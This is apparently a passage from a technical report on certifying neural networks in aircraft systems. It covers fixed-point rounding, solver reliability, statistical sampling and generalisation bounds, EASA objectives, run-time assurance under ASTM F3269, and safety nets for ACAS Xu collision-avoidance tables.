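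A fuel gauge needs the opposite guarantee, because the dangerous error is to show more fuel than the tanks hold. An altimeter needs bounds in both directions, because reading too high and reading too low are both dangerous. A pair of networks, one never too high and the other never too low, would enclose the correct value, and the gap between their outputs would bound the error. Errors in the safe direction need a limit too, since a stopping-distance program that always showed 5 km would never underestimate but would be useless.

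### Whether the proof holds on the flight computer

The solver's constraints describe exact real numbers, but a flight computer rounds its results. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) illustrates the danger with a robot that drives towards a wall. The robot may choose any forward speed that does not carry it past the wall before its next decision. This rule is provably safe in exact arithmetic, but when the robot has almost reached the wall, the slightest upward rounding of its speed causes a collision. Extra digits of precision do not remove the problem, so the designers have to change the rule, for instance by letting the robot reverse.

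EASA's 2024 Concept Paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, distinguishes the trained model from the inference model, the version that runs on the aircraft. Five objectives, IMP-01 to IMP-05, govern the conversion from one to the other. IMP-05 requires development assurance for the software or hardware that runs the inference model, and for software EASA expects to rely largely on DO-178C. The table lists the other four objectives and shows how they apply to a gauge whose output may differ from the trained model's by at most 6 kg.

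| Objective | What the applicant must do | For the gauge |
|---|---|---|
| IMP-01 | Write the requirements for implementation, including the tolerance between the outputs of the two models | Set the 6 kg tolerance |
| IMP-02 | Validate the description of the trained model and those requirements | Justify 6 kg within the error budget |
| IMP-03 | Give any derived requirements to the system engineers, including those who assess safety | Tell them that outputs may shift by 6 kg |
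| IMP-04 | Identify every change made after training and validate its effect on behaviour and performance | Show that the change of number format stays within 6 kg |

EASA allows changes to the arithmetic at this stage, such as the use of fixed-point numbers, provided that the model's behaviour stays the same within the tolerance. A change with a larger effect must go back to the verification of the learning process. A later objective, IMP-06, requires the applicant to verify that the changes preserved the model's defined properties, and EASA expects this to require specific methods such as formal proof. If the maximum error is one of those properties, running the model on the test data before and after the changes is weak evidence, because it shows how much the output shifted only at the tested inputs.

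Rounding can easily use up the tolerance. Fixed-point numbers keep a set number of binary digits after the point, and truncating a number to 10 such digits loses up to 1/1,024. Suppose the gauge's last unit adds 12 products, and an output of 1 stands for 20,000 kg. Truncating each product separately can lower the result by 12/1,024, or 234 kg. Adding the full products and truncating only the sum limits the loss to 20 kg. With 16 binary digits after the point, even truncating each product separately loses less than 4 kg in total. Rounding in the earlier layers adds further error. Truncation errors all have the same sign, so averaging does not cancel them.

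*Incremental Verification of Fixed-Point Implementations of Neural Networks* (2020) warns that a developer might assume it is harmless to change only the number of bits in a network already judged safe. Accumulated rounding errors can change that verdict, especially in larger networks.

Proving properties of the rounded network directly is harder in theory than for the exact one. Questions about exact ReLU networks are in the class NP, so a computer can check an answer quickly if given the right evidence. Teuber and colleagues note that the problem is PSPACE-hard for fixed-point networks, so it is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) shows that a moderate amount of memory is enough to solve the problem for floating-point formats with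 a fixed range of exponents. These are worst-case results, and a particular small network may be much easier to verify.

Teuber and colleagues avoid the harder problem by splitting the proof in two. They first prove that the exact network remains safe even if its output shifts by up to a stated amount, δ. Then a program called Daisy chooses a fixed-point format and proves that rounding never shifts the output by more than δ. To bound the maximum error, the two error bounds are added. If the exact network stays within 30 kg of the tank model and rounding adds at most 6 kg, the flight version stays within 36 kg of the tank model.

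The size of δ determines how many bits the network needs. The simple robot controller could tolerate a shift of 0.25 in its speed, and numbers of at most 17 bits were enough. Two networks from a research version of a vertical collision-avoidance system, each with six layers of 45 units, needed 42 bits when every number had the same length. Developers who shrink networks for small computers often use 8 bits, which would be too few for this proof. Allowing for δ lengthened the proofs from about 19 to 27 minutes for one network and from 16 to 19 minutes for the other, and generating the fixed-point code took under two hours for each. The proofs cover a property of encounters between aircraft, not the distance from a reference.

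Rounding error is easier to account for with overestimating surrogates. Ordinary rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so if a network has no negative weights and its tanh routine never decreases as its input increases, the same is true of the network's rounded output. Checking the majoring points with the flight code on the flight computer therefore covers rounding as well.

### Trust in the solver

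A solver is a large program that may contain mistakes. An engineer can catch a false counterexample by running the network on it and seeing that the limit holds. A false proof is much worse, because it gives no particular input to check.

Ladner and colleagues recorded wrong answers or missing counterexamples for 8 of the 13 tools. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 such cases, and the winner had one. Some of these cases came from faults in reporting counterexamples, not from false proofs. False proofs can also go undetected, because the rules accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. In one set of 200 questions about image networks, ACT claimed to have proved all of them, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may have a better method for those networks, but the designers had removed most questions with known counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "proved"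 would also have received full marks.

The organisers include some questions with known answers and others with deliberately hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN gave its one wrong answer in the set with hidden counterexamples.

Rounding affects the solver as well as the flight computer. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic but run on processors that round, although PyRAT can account for its own rounding. Mixed-integer solvers also usually accept values slightly different from 0 or 1 for a yes-or-no variable. In the constraint t ≤ uz with u = 1,000, accepting z = 0.00001 instead of 0 would allow an output of 0.01 from a unit that should be off. Tight values of l and u limit this effect and make the solver faster.

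The competition has the same difficulty with borderline cases. Its referee runs each counterexample on a standard program. A violation of up to 0.0001 in the output earns points but does not count as proof that another tool was wrong. An engineer who needs an error of at most 40 kg should therefore have the solver prove a slightly smaller bound.

Developers who rely on a solver's proofs would have to qualify it under DO-178C. Running two solvers helps only if they are independent, and the simple tool in the competition uses the same bound-propagation library as α,β-CROWN. A group at Stony Brook University created the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, in two months, largely with the AI programming tool Claude Code. It answered 3,108 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition, against 3,164 for the winner, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers. Despite this record, its developers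 would have difficulty meeting qualification requirements written for tools that people design and review.

A better approach may be for the solver to write out its proof, listing the cases into which it divided the problem and the arithmetic that settles each one. A much smaller program could then check the proof, and an authority would need to trust only that program. Some solvers already do this, but the competition does not yet require it, and the organisers describe it as a long-term goal.

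### Large perception networks and tasks without a formula

Sidrane and colleagues did not expect their method to work for networks with a million or more weights, but size alone is no longer a barrier for the best tools. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties posed for an image classifier with 138 million weights. However, each property covered only small changes to the pixels of one picture, a tiny part of the camera's input range.

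The proofs about camera movement show how small these regions can be. In one set, the tools proved for 93 of 100 cases that the output of an indoor-object classifier stays the same when the camera moves, but the movements were on the order of 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees. An aircraft on approach travels 0.01 mm in well under a microsecond.

Training a classifier to be easier to verify helps only partly. One network trained this way labelled 83.5% of small colour photographs correctly. For 66% of the photographs, α,β-CROWN proved that the label was correct and would stay the same if every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its full range. For another 6.6%, it reached no answer within the limit of 1,000 seconds per photograph.

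To cover more than one camera image at a time, researchers attached a second network to the taxiing controller. This network generates the image from the aircraft's position, its heading error and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The combined network has only these four inputs, so a solver can cover large regions of them. The proof applies to every image the second network can generate, but real images with snow or a cracked lens may lie outside that set.

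Even with faster solvers, engineers could not bound a network's error without a reference for the correct output. No formula gives the position of a runway in an arbitrary picture, so the solver has nothing to compare with the network's answer. Engineers can still prove that a runway detector's output stays within the frame, or that it barely moves when the pixels of a labelled picture change slightly. Neither proof bounds the distance between the reported runway and the real one in an unlabelled picture.

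## Estimating error from samples when proof is out of reach

A camera network has too many inputs to check on a grid, and no formula gives the correct answers a solver would need. Some smaller components have only a few inputs, but their reference is a simulation that takes a second per point. In both cases engineers can draw inputs at random, compare each output with the correct answer, and count how often the error exceeds the limit. From that count they can bound the probability of exceeding the limit, with a stated confidence, but not the maximum error, because an input nobody drew may produce a larger one.

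### How many samples a claim needs

Suppose the limit is 40 kg, and let p be the unknown probability that a randomly drawn input gives an error above it. One sample stays within the limit with probability 1 − p, and M independent samples all do so with probability (1 − p)ᴹ. An engineer wants to claim that p is below some small number ε. If the claim is false, p is at least ε, and the chance of seeing no failure is at most (1 − ε)ᴹ. The engineer therefore chooses M so that this chance is no larger than a small number δ:

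(1 − ε)ᴹ ≤ δ

M ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε)

For small ε, M is close to ln(1/δ)/ε. With ε = 10⁻⁹ and δ = 0.001, which corresponds to 99.9% confidence, M is about 6.9 billion independent samples, all of which must be within the limit.

The 99.9% confidence level means a network that breaks the limit on one input in a billion, or more often, has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing this test. It is not the probability that the network is acceptable. The chance of accepting a bad network grows with repeated attempts. If a developer trains 50 unacceptable networks and submits whichever one passes, the chance that at least one passes can reach 5%.

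Half the time, all 7 billion samples would miss a region that covers one input in ten billion, however large the error inside it. For the same reason, 63,000 random samples at each fuel level missed the worst errors of the Stanford neural fuel gauge. At 99.9% confidence, that many samples only show that errors larger than the largest one found occur in fewer than about one state in 9,000.

If a sample exceeds the limit, the test fails. An engineer who decides beforehand to allow one such sample needs about 9.2 billion samples instead of 6.9 billion. Zakrzewski suggested raising the limit to the largest error seen. The same formula holds for the new limit, because if a fraction ε of inputs exceeds some level, the chance that all M samples fall below that level is still (1 − ε)ᴹ. But the new limit must fit the error budget.

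### Simulation and flight test

Zakrzewski proposed this zero-failure rule in his 2004 patent application for networks with too many inputs for his grid. He compared it with the Chernoff bound, which holds for any number of failures and requires ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) samples. With ε and δ both at 10⁻⁹, the Chernoff bound requires 10¹⁹ samples and the zero-failure rule about 2 × 10¹⁰. At one microsecond per sample, a single processor would need about 317,000 years for the Chernoff bound and under six hours for the zero-failure rule. The Chernoff bound requires so many samples because it allows for failure rates near one half, where an estimated frequency is least certain. Such a rate doesn't need to be measured precisely, because the network would be rejected anyway.

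The number of samples required does not depend on the number of inputs, but sampling has little advantage for small problems. With ε and δ at 10⁻⁶, Zakrzewski's rule requires 14 million samples, while his grids for fuel gauges gave a guarantee with one to ten million points.

Flight testing produces independent samples slowly, partly because successive readings resemble each other. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* for a network that locates a runway in camera images. The network's errors stayed correlated for about three seconds, so each independent sample took about that much flight time. The table applies that figure to the zero-failure rule at 99.9% confidence.

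| Claimed probability of exceeding the limit | Samples without a failure | Fast surrogate, 1 µs per sample | Detailed simulation, 1 s per sample on 1,000 computers | Flight, one sample every 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 6,905 | 7 ms | 7 s | 6 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 691,000 | 0.7 s | 12 minutes | 580 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ | 69 million | 69 s | 19 hours | 58,000 hours |
| 10⁻⁹ | 6.9 billion | 1.9 hours | 80 days | 5.8 million hours |

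A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 19 years to collect the samples in the last row. Each sample also needs a correct answer, which in flight has to come from a better instrument or from people labeling the pictures.

The limits in the safety rules are rates per flight hour, whereas a sample is a single calculation. The conversion depends on how long an error lasts. A gauge that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 calculations an hour. If each error lasts for one calculation, the probability per calculation must be below 10⁻⁹/36,000, or 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴, for errors to occur less than once in a billion hours. (The patent application mistakenly gives 2.78 × 10⁻¹³.) Showing this with 99.9% confidence takes about 250 trillion samples, or nearly eight years at a microsecond each. If each error lasts an hour, because the aircraft stays at an unfavourable fuel level and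 pitch, a probability of 10⁻⁹ per calculation is low enough.

The brief errors that need the most samples are often the least harmful. Zakrzewski pointed out that later filtering may remove an isolated wrong value, so that only several in a row would matter. If three in a row were needed and the errors were independent, each could have a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁵. But he warned that an input that causes a failure is likely to be followed by similar ones.

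He also calculated the probability of failure itself, which requires a starting assumption about p. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the expected value of p after M samples without a failure is 1/(M + 2), or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ after 7 billion. Safety analysts can use this number more easily than a confidence level, but the starting assumption can decide the result. If an analyst assumes that p cannot exceed 10⁻⁶, no number of failures will change that conclusion.

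### Generalisation bounds in EASA's guidance

EASA uses a different kind of statistical statement, about average error. Under objective LM-04, applicants provide quantified guarantees about the generalisation gap, the difference between the average error during development and the average error in operation:

G = |E_out − E_in|

E_in is the average error on the training data and E_out the average error expected in service. A guarantee has a tolerance ε and a probability δ:

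Probability(G < ε) > 1 − δ

The probability refers to the data sets of a given size that the developers might have drawn, and δ accounts for the chance that they draw an unrepresentative set and the guarantee fails. In the zero-failure rule, ε is a frequency of failure, while in EASA's formula it is an amount of average error. A reviewer who confuses the two will badly misjudge a certification claim.

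EASA gives one formula for the tolerance as an example. It uses the VC dimension, named after the mathematicians Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which measures how flexible a family of yes-or-no models is. It is the largest number of points that models in the family can label in every possible way. For straight lines that divide a plane it is three, because a line can split three points (not in a row) in all eight ways but can never split four points in all sixteen. For a family with VC dimension d and N training points, the formula is

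G < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

With d = 10,000, N = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.001, the first term is 10,000 × ln(200) = 52,983 and the second is 6.9. The bound is √0.053, or about 0.23 on an error scale of 0 to 1. A network with a 1% error rate on its training data could therefore have an error rate of up to 24% in service. With a VC dimension of a million, the bound would be 0.83, which is close to useless. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data.

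Applicants can get a much smaller bound from a test set that played no part in training. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of n independent values between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of the sample differs from the true average by at most

√[ln(2/δ) / (2n)]

For a million test points and δ = 0.001, this is about 0.002. It is far below 0.23 because the network is fixed before testing begins, so the formula need not cover every model that training might have produced. The VC formula would need about 40 billion training points to match it. The disadvantage, as EASA notes, is that the applicant needs a large test set in addition to the training data.

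Two later objectives use the test set. Under LM-09, the applicant measures the trained model's performance on it and passes the result to the safety assessment. Under LM-14, the applicant uses it to verify the bounds promised under LM-04. With 10,000 points, Hoeffding's inequality leaves an uncertainty of about 0.02, which is too large to verify a promised gap of 0.01. Verifying that gap would take at least 38,000 points.

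Neither bound limits the maximum error. If 1 on the error scale represents 20 tonnes, a full tank, the Hoeffding margin for a million test points is 39 kg. An average error of 10 kg in the test would then put the true average at no more than 49 kg. The error could still be a full tank on about one input in 400 and zero on the rest.

The same million points support a much stronger claim if the engineer counts errors above the limit instead of averaging. If no error exceeded 40 kg, the engineer can be 99.9% confident that fewer than one input in 145,000 produces an error above that limit. EASA does not prescribe this count, so an applicant has to choose it as a metric.

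### What the studies found

EASA worked out much of its approach with Daedalean, the Swiss company developing the traffic detector. According to *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the two organisations' first joint project ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and examined how well neural networks generalise, with landing guidance as its example. The second ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and used traffic detection as its example. EASA's remark about oversized bounds draws on the first project.

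Daedalean's project with the FAA, which ran from September 2020 to September 2021, evaluated a landing system quantitatively. Balduzzi and colleagues explain that recent theory produces valid but weak bounds for large networks. In one example, the theory guaranteed an accuracy of just over 5% for an image classifier that achieved 65% on validation images. They therefore recommend calculating bounds from test data and using the theoretical bounds to check for overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely.

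Their network estimates six quantities that describe the runway's shape and position in the image, along with an uncertainty for each. The researchers divided every error by that predicted uncertainty. For the horizontal position of the vanishing point, where the runway's edges would meet, these scaled errors averaged 0.284. They calculated that if a million test images had given the same result, the true average would lie between 0.255 and 0.313 and the true standard deviation between 0.37 and 0.74. The bounds for all six quantities together would have a one in ten million probability of failure.

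Balduzzi and colleagues assumed a validation set of a million images, which they described as optimistic. The set they actually used was smaller. Collecting a million images would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, at six frames a second, and 20 professional annotators would need about six weeks to label them.

The flight tests in Florida in March 2021 covered 18 approaches over two flights. The system temporarily lost its guidance on two approaches, both in the same flight. With so few approaches, the true loss rate could be as high as 31% at 95% confidence. On the other flight, wrong runway data in a database made the guidance slightly inaccurate, and a bound on the network's error would not cover that error in the data.

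The European Union later paid for a broader study, MLEAP, in which the French testing institute LNE, Airbus Protect and the software company Numalis looked for ways to meet EASA's objectives. It ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with a budget of €1.475 million (EASA, 2024). The researchers tried generalisation bounds on speech recognition for air traffic control, on damage detection in photographs of aircraft, and on ACAS Xu. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues report in *MLEAP* that the bounds were precise for networks of moderate size and inconclusive for deep ones. Some measures of a network's complexity were misleading because they improved as generalisation got worse.

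Given these results, the practical way for applicants to meet LM-04 for a deep network is to use large test sets. The bounds work for a small surrogate, but an engineer can often prove a maximum error for such a network instead.

### Assuming a shape for the rare errors

Some methods estimate very small probabilities from few samples by assuming how errors are distributed. Balduzzi and colleagues assumed that their scaled errors follow a normal distribution. With a mean of 0.313 and a standard deviation of 0.739, the chance of an error above 5 on that scale would be about one in ten billion. Counting failures in a million independent images could at best show that the chance is below seven in a million. The difference, a factor of tens of thousands, comes entirely from the assumption, and the researchers observed that their data departed from a normal distribution mostly at the extremes.

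Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a certificate for AI systems in general, modelled on aviation. An authority first fixes an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs to which it applies. The developer then uses a statistical tool, RoMA, to estimate an upper limit on the system's failure rate without looking inside the model. (They write δ for the acceptable probability and ε for the range of inputs, so neither symbol means what it does in the zero-failure rule or in EASA's formula.)

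RoMA makes many small random changes to one input and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer for each. It checks whether these values follow a normal distribution, and if they do not, it applies a transformation that may make them normal. It then uses the normal distribution to estimate the probability of a failure. Its extension, gRoMA, repeats this for many inputs of one category, averages the probabilities, and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error of that average.

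Levy and Perl cite a comparison on the ACAS Xu networks in which RoMA's estimates differed from the true probabilities by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes, while exact counting took hours. If that difference is in percentage points, the comparison is little evidence that RoMA is accurate for rare failures. For a true probability of one in 100,000, an estimate half a percentage point too high is wrong by a factor of about 500. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the normality assumption does not hold for every kind of input. The more useful part for aviation is the separation of the authority's choice of a limit from the developer's measurement, since EASA currently leaves the acceptable level to the applicant.

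Conformal prediction, which Galibert and colleagues list among the analyses that can supplement generalisation bounds, makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. A developer runs the network on 999 labelled images that have been set aside and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. The error on the next image then has at least a 99% chance of being no larger than the 990th value, and at least a 99.9% chance of being no larger than the greatest value. To reduce the chance of exceeding the bound to one in ten million, the developer would still need ten million images. The method also requires the next image to come from the same source as the others.

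### Whether the samples are independent

Errors in video frames taken close together are correlated, so the frames are not independent samples. At six frames a second, with errors correlated over three seconds, every 18 frames count as roughly one sample. The million hypothetical images would count as about 56,000, and the uncertainty in the landing network's average error would grow from 0.029 to 0.12.

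Correlation can do more damage when a safety argument relies on several failures in a row being unlikely. The landing system stops tracking a runway after a set number of consecutive missed detections. Balduzzi and colleagues calculated the chance of this happening within five minutes if the network misses one frame in ten and the misses are independent. The chance is 1.6% if five consecutive misses end the tracking, and about one in six million if it takes ten. If the network still missed one frame in ten but 90% of misses were followed by another, runs of ten misses would occur about seven times in five minutes, so an interruption would be almost certain. Misses with this pattern are correlated over 2.8 seconds, close to what the researchers measured for the errors of the network that estimates the runway's position. They assumed independence for simplicity and said that a complete assessment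 would include the correlations.

Frames from the same runway also share its markings, lighting and surroundings. When Balduzzi and colleagues calculated their bounds, they left out one runway where the network's errors had a clear bias, probably for lack of training data. This kept the bias from distorting a later part of the analysis, but it means the bounds apply only to runways like those that remained. The sample size for a claim about runways in general is the number of runways tested, however many frames the cameras recorded at each. If an applicant tests 30 randomly chosen runways and finds no bias at any of them, up to 9.5% of all runways could still have one, at 95% confidence.

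Simulations can lose independence too. If an engineer spreads 7 billion samples over 1,000 computers that all start their random number generators from the same value, each computer tests the same 7 million inputs. Zakrzewski recommended having one processor generate all the inputs and the others evaluate them.

### Whether the samples come from the right inputs

The probability p always belongs to a particular way of drawing inputs. Engineers who sample a fuel gauge's range evenly learn what share of the range is bad, whereas the safety assessment needs the share of flying time. If the aircraft never spends more than r times as much of its time in any part of the range as the even sampling does, then

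p in flight ≤ r × p in the test

The factor r grows quickly with the number of inputs. Suppose a gauge depends on five independent quantities, and each one is at most four times as concentrated in flight as in the test. Then r can be as high as 4⁵ = 1,024, and 7 billion samples without a failure support an upper bound of about 10⁻⁶ on the probability of failure in flight, instead of 10⁻⁹. To recover the 10⁻⁹ bound, the engineer can draw about a thousand times as many samples or draw them from a realistic model of flights.

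A realistic model of flights has to be built from flight records, which contain few dangerous situations. Balduzzi and colleagues divided three position parameters into 1,000 cells and found that their data filled about 700. The empty cells were mostly combinations that are dangerous to fly, such as a steep approach far off the runway's centre line. Simulated images can fill them, but the sample's realism then also depends on how closely those images match a camera's.

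The distribution can also change after approval. If snow-covered airports made up 1% of the test images but new routes make them 40% of an airline's landings, r for those images is 40. A failure rate that met the limit over the old mixture may then be up to 40 times the limit, even with unchanged software.

### The dispute over average and maximum error

Critics object that sampling cannot show compliance with a requirement to stay within 40 kg over the whole input range, because the requirement is not stated as an average or a probability. For a target of 95% accuracy, Galibert and colleagues raise the related question of how the remaining 5% of errors are distributed. Errors spread thinly over all flights and errors concentrated on one approach to one airport can have the same average but very different consequences.

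Zakrzewski anticipated that authorities used to deterministic verification would resist sampling, and offered several replies. Aerospace engineers already rely on random simulation for algorithms too complex to analyse, such as a look-up table that stores an optimised control policy. A neural fuel gauge acts like a sensor, and authorities accept statistics about sensors. The reference tank model is also uncertain, so even a proof leaves statistical uncertainty about the real tank, and sampling adds only a little more. Defenders can also point to the limits for navigation and altimetry, which already specify how often an aircraft may exceed them.

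The comparison with a sensor is the weakest of these. Two aircraft in the same situation get different sensor noise, but two copies of a frozen network make the same mistake. If the network is biased at only one airport, an aircraft based at that airport would encounter the error on every landing there. The defenders can partly answer this, because the FAA's own probabilities are averages over the whole fleet. The probability also remains meaningful even though the program is deterministic, because its inputs vary in flight.

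The argument about the reference is stronger, but it only works when the added uncertainty is small by comparison. It applies to a surrogate that engineers have tested on billions of simulated states, but not to a camera network tested on a million correlated frames.

Lohn (2020), of Georgetown University, made a more basic objection. He argued that the best-known image and speech networks of the time failed orders of magnitude more often than the systems that authorities certify for critical uses, even on inputs drawn from the conditions they were designed for. Networks have improved since, but the airport-sign reader of 2023 was still wrong in about one detection in a hundred. A network with that error rate has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing even 700 independent tests without a failure. For perception at that standard, a short test is enough to show that a single image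 cannot be trusted on its own, so the difficulty of collecting billions of samples is irrelevant.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the requirement is explicit. A bound on average error satisfies neither an absolute limit nor a limit on how often errors may exceed a value. Counting exceedances can satisfy the latter if the samples are independent and come from realistic flights. An applicant who can only sample would therefore have to ask the safety engineers whether the function can tolerate, for example, an error above 40 kg once in 100,000 flight hours. If it can, the applicant could simulate whole flights instead of single readings. Each flight would then be one independent sample, and the applicant would not have to guess how long an error lasts. Reaching 99.9% confidence would take about 691,000 one-hour flights with no error above 40 kg. If the error must never exceed 40 kg,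 the applicant needs a proof or a different design.

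## Limiting the output in flight

Engineers who cannot prove that a network stays within a limit can still keep the system within it by using run-time assurance, in which simpler, conventional code controls in flight whether the network's output takes effect. Development under DO-178C aims to remove mistakes before the first flight, while run-time assurance limits the harm from any that remain.

### The parts of the architecture

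The approach goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed for control systems in 1998. A capable but hard-to-verify controller does the work, and a simple, well-verified one takes over if it misbehaves. ASTM International, an American standards body, turned the idea into an aviation standard called F3269. The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), divides the system into five parts:

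1. The complex function, here the network, calculates its output.
2. The input manager checks incoming data. It rejects values that are out of range or not numbers, and checks that independent measurements agree, for example that the altitude is changing at the rate the vertical-speed sensor reports.
3. The safety monitor uses the checked data to decide whether the aircraft or the network's output is heading out of limits.
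4. The switch passes on exactly one output, chosen by the monitor.
5. The recovery function, or backup, supplies an output that keeps the aircraft safe.

The network may be entirely unverified, but the other four parts need development assurance.

The monitor must act before the aircraft reaches the limit. Suppose a learned autopilot must keep an aircraft at least 500 ft above the ground. The aircraft is descending at 50 ft per second, the monitor and switch need one second to act, and the backup then pulls up at 8 ft per second squared. The aircraft loses 50 ft during the delay and 50²/(2 × 8) = 156 ft during the pull-up, so the monitor must trigger at 706 ft or higher. At 100 ft per second, the trigger height rises to 1,225 ft. F3269 therefore separates the predefined bounds, which the aircraft must not cross, from the trigger threshold, and allows both to vary in flight.

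The US Air Force's automatic ground-collision system for the F-16 works this way, with the pilot as the complex function. The pilot flies until impact is imminent, an autopilot recovers the aircraft, and the pilot regains control once it is clear of the terrain.

### What clipping, comparison and switching guarantee

Clipping is the simplest protection. If the code limits a control-surface command to 3°, the surface never receives a larger command, whatever the network calculates. Engineers can guarantee this without analyzing the network, so clipping is a good way to enforce an authority limit, but it does little to improve the accuracy of a fuel gauge.

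Bounding the error in flight requires something to compare the output with. For fuel, an independent estimate is the mass loaded before departure minus the mass that the engines' flow meters have recorded. Suppose this estimate is always within 150 kg of the true mass. If the system accepts the network's reading only when the two differ by at most T, an accepted reading is wrong by at most

T + 150 kg

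To meet a limit of 200 kg, T can be at most 50 kg. But a network that is always within 40 kg of the true mass can differ from the estimate by up to 190 kg, so the system would reject many correct readings. Setting T to 190 kg ends the false alarms but raises the guaranteed maximum error to 340 kg. In general, if the network's normal error is at most e and the estimate's is at most r, the guaranteed maximum error without false alarms is e + 2r. With e at 40 kg, meeting the 200 kg limit would require an estimate within 80 kg of the true mass. An estimate that good would meet the limit without the network, which would only improve the usual accuracy.

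The system could instead clip the network's reading to within 150 kg of the estimate. That band always contains the true mass, so clipping never increases the error. The table compares the methods when the tanks hold 4,900 kg, the estimate is 5,000 kg and the network reads 8,000 kg.

| Method | Gauge shows | Error | Guaranteed maximum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip to the tank's capacity | 8,000 kg | 3,100 kg | 20,000 kg |
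| Clip to within 150 kg of the estimate | 5,150 kg | 250 kg | 300 kg |
| Switch to the estimate if they differ by more than 190 kg | 5,000 kg | 100 kg | 340 kg |

The last two guarantees depend on the estimate being accurate to within 150 kg. If 2,000 kg of fuel leaks from a tank, the flow meters do not record it. The estimate stays at 5,000 kg while the tanks hold 3,000, and clipping would raise a correct reading of 3,000 kg to 4,850. Clipping alone would hide the leak, so the system should also warn the crew that the network's reading and the estimate disagree.

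Clipping can also depend on the aircraft's state. A control barrier function measures how far the aircraft is from an unsafe state, and a filter changes the command just enough to keep that measure from falling too fast. For the 500 ft floor, a filter might limit the descent rate to one tenth of the remaining height per second, which is 100 ft per second at 1,000 ft above the floor and 10 ft per second at 100 ft. The autopilot keeps control throughout, but engineers must allow for the time the aircraft takes to respond. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) is about such a filter on the VISTA F-16, a fighter modified for research.

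### What F3269 requires, and whether regulators accept it

F3269 requires designers to calculate the system's coverage, the set of conditions in which a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a backup can handle it, and to use the system only in those conditions. They must also measure every delay from sensor to completed recovery, prevent harmful jolts when the output switches to a different source, and detect failures of the monitor, switch and backup.

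The standard gives no numbers for any of this. It only recommends that the designer choose a threshold with an acceptable false alarm rate and that the specification of the surrounding system include that rate. A claim of compliance with F3269 therefore does not show how often the monitor interrupts a healthy network.

Developers could retrain a network after approval with little new certification work, because the approval rests mainly on the monitor and backup. The new network may trigger the monitor more often, so the false-alarm and switching rates should be rechecked.

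ASTM envisaged applicants using the first edition of its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017) as a means of compliance. In the 2021 edition, it acknowledged that no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with complex functions. ASTM wrote the standard for drones but says parts of it may suit crewed aircraft.

An FAA software specialist helped develop F3269 and co-wrote a paper explaining it, but this does not mean the FAA has accepted the standard. The FAA accepted ASTM's standard for the remote identification of drones by publishing a notice that named the exact version, F3586-22, and it appears to have published no such notice for F3269. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a June 2026 report in the US National Transportation Library, assessed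 run-time assurance and still recommended new standards and certification processes for AI. An applicant who wants to rely on F3269 should expect to negotiate its use for each project.

### Safety nets for collision-avoidance tables

Monitors have to detect errors as they happen. For a network that compresses a finished table, engineers can find the errors beforehand by running the network at every grid point. They store the correct advice for each point where the network's advice differs from the table's. In flight, the program rounds the inputs to the nearest grid point. If that point is among the stored exceptions, the program gives the stored advice; otherwise it runs the network. The network and its stored exceptions together are called a safety net.

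The first version, published in 2021 for the horizontal part of ACAS Xu, worked with boxes of inputs instead of single points. Mathieu Damour and colleagues divided a reduced input range into 304,000 boxes along the table's grid lines, with both aircraft's speeds fixed and no time left before loss of vertical separation. A verification tool checked whether the advice the network could give anywhere in a box was consistent with the table. Two slower solvers, one of them Reluplex, checked the boxes it could not settle. The team stored the table's entries for every box that was still unproved. The networks agreed with the table in about 95% of cases. They took up 122 to 218 MB, and the stored entries took up less than 0.2 MB.

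In August 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reported a larger study by researchers at the German Aerospace Center. They compared network sizes, three activation functions and two ways of presenting the answers, training each combination five times. They then built complete safety nets for simplified open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems. The table gives memory in MiB (about a million bytes each). The exception counts are calculated from the average agreement, and the last row gives the space the advice alone would take at one byte per grid point.

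| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Hidden layers in each | 3 of 100 units | 5 of 100 units |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Network agrees with table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Exceptions, about | 7,500 | 814,000 |
| Memory for networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain table of advice | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

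The large savings the researchers report come from comparing these totals with the 4 GiB or more that the ACAS Xu table would need, but the tables they compressed were far smaller. The horizontal version, for example, fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 ft per second. Without compression, the advice from these small tables would take less memory than the safety nets.

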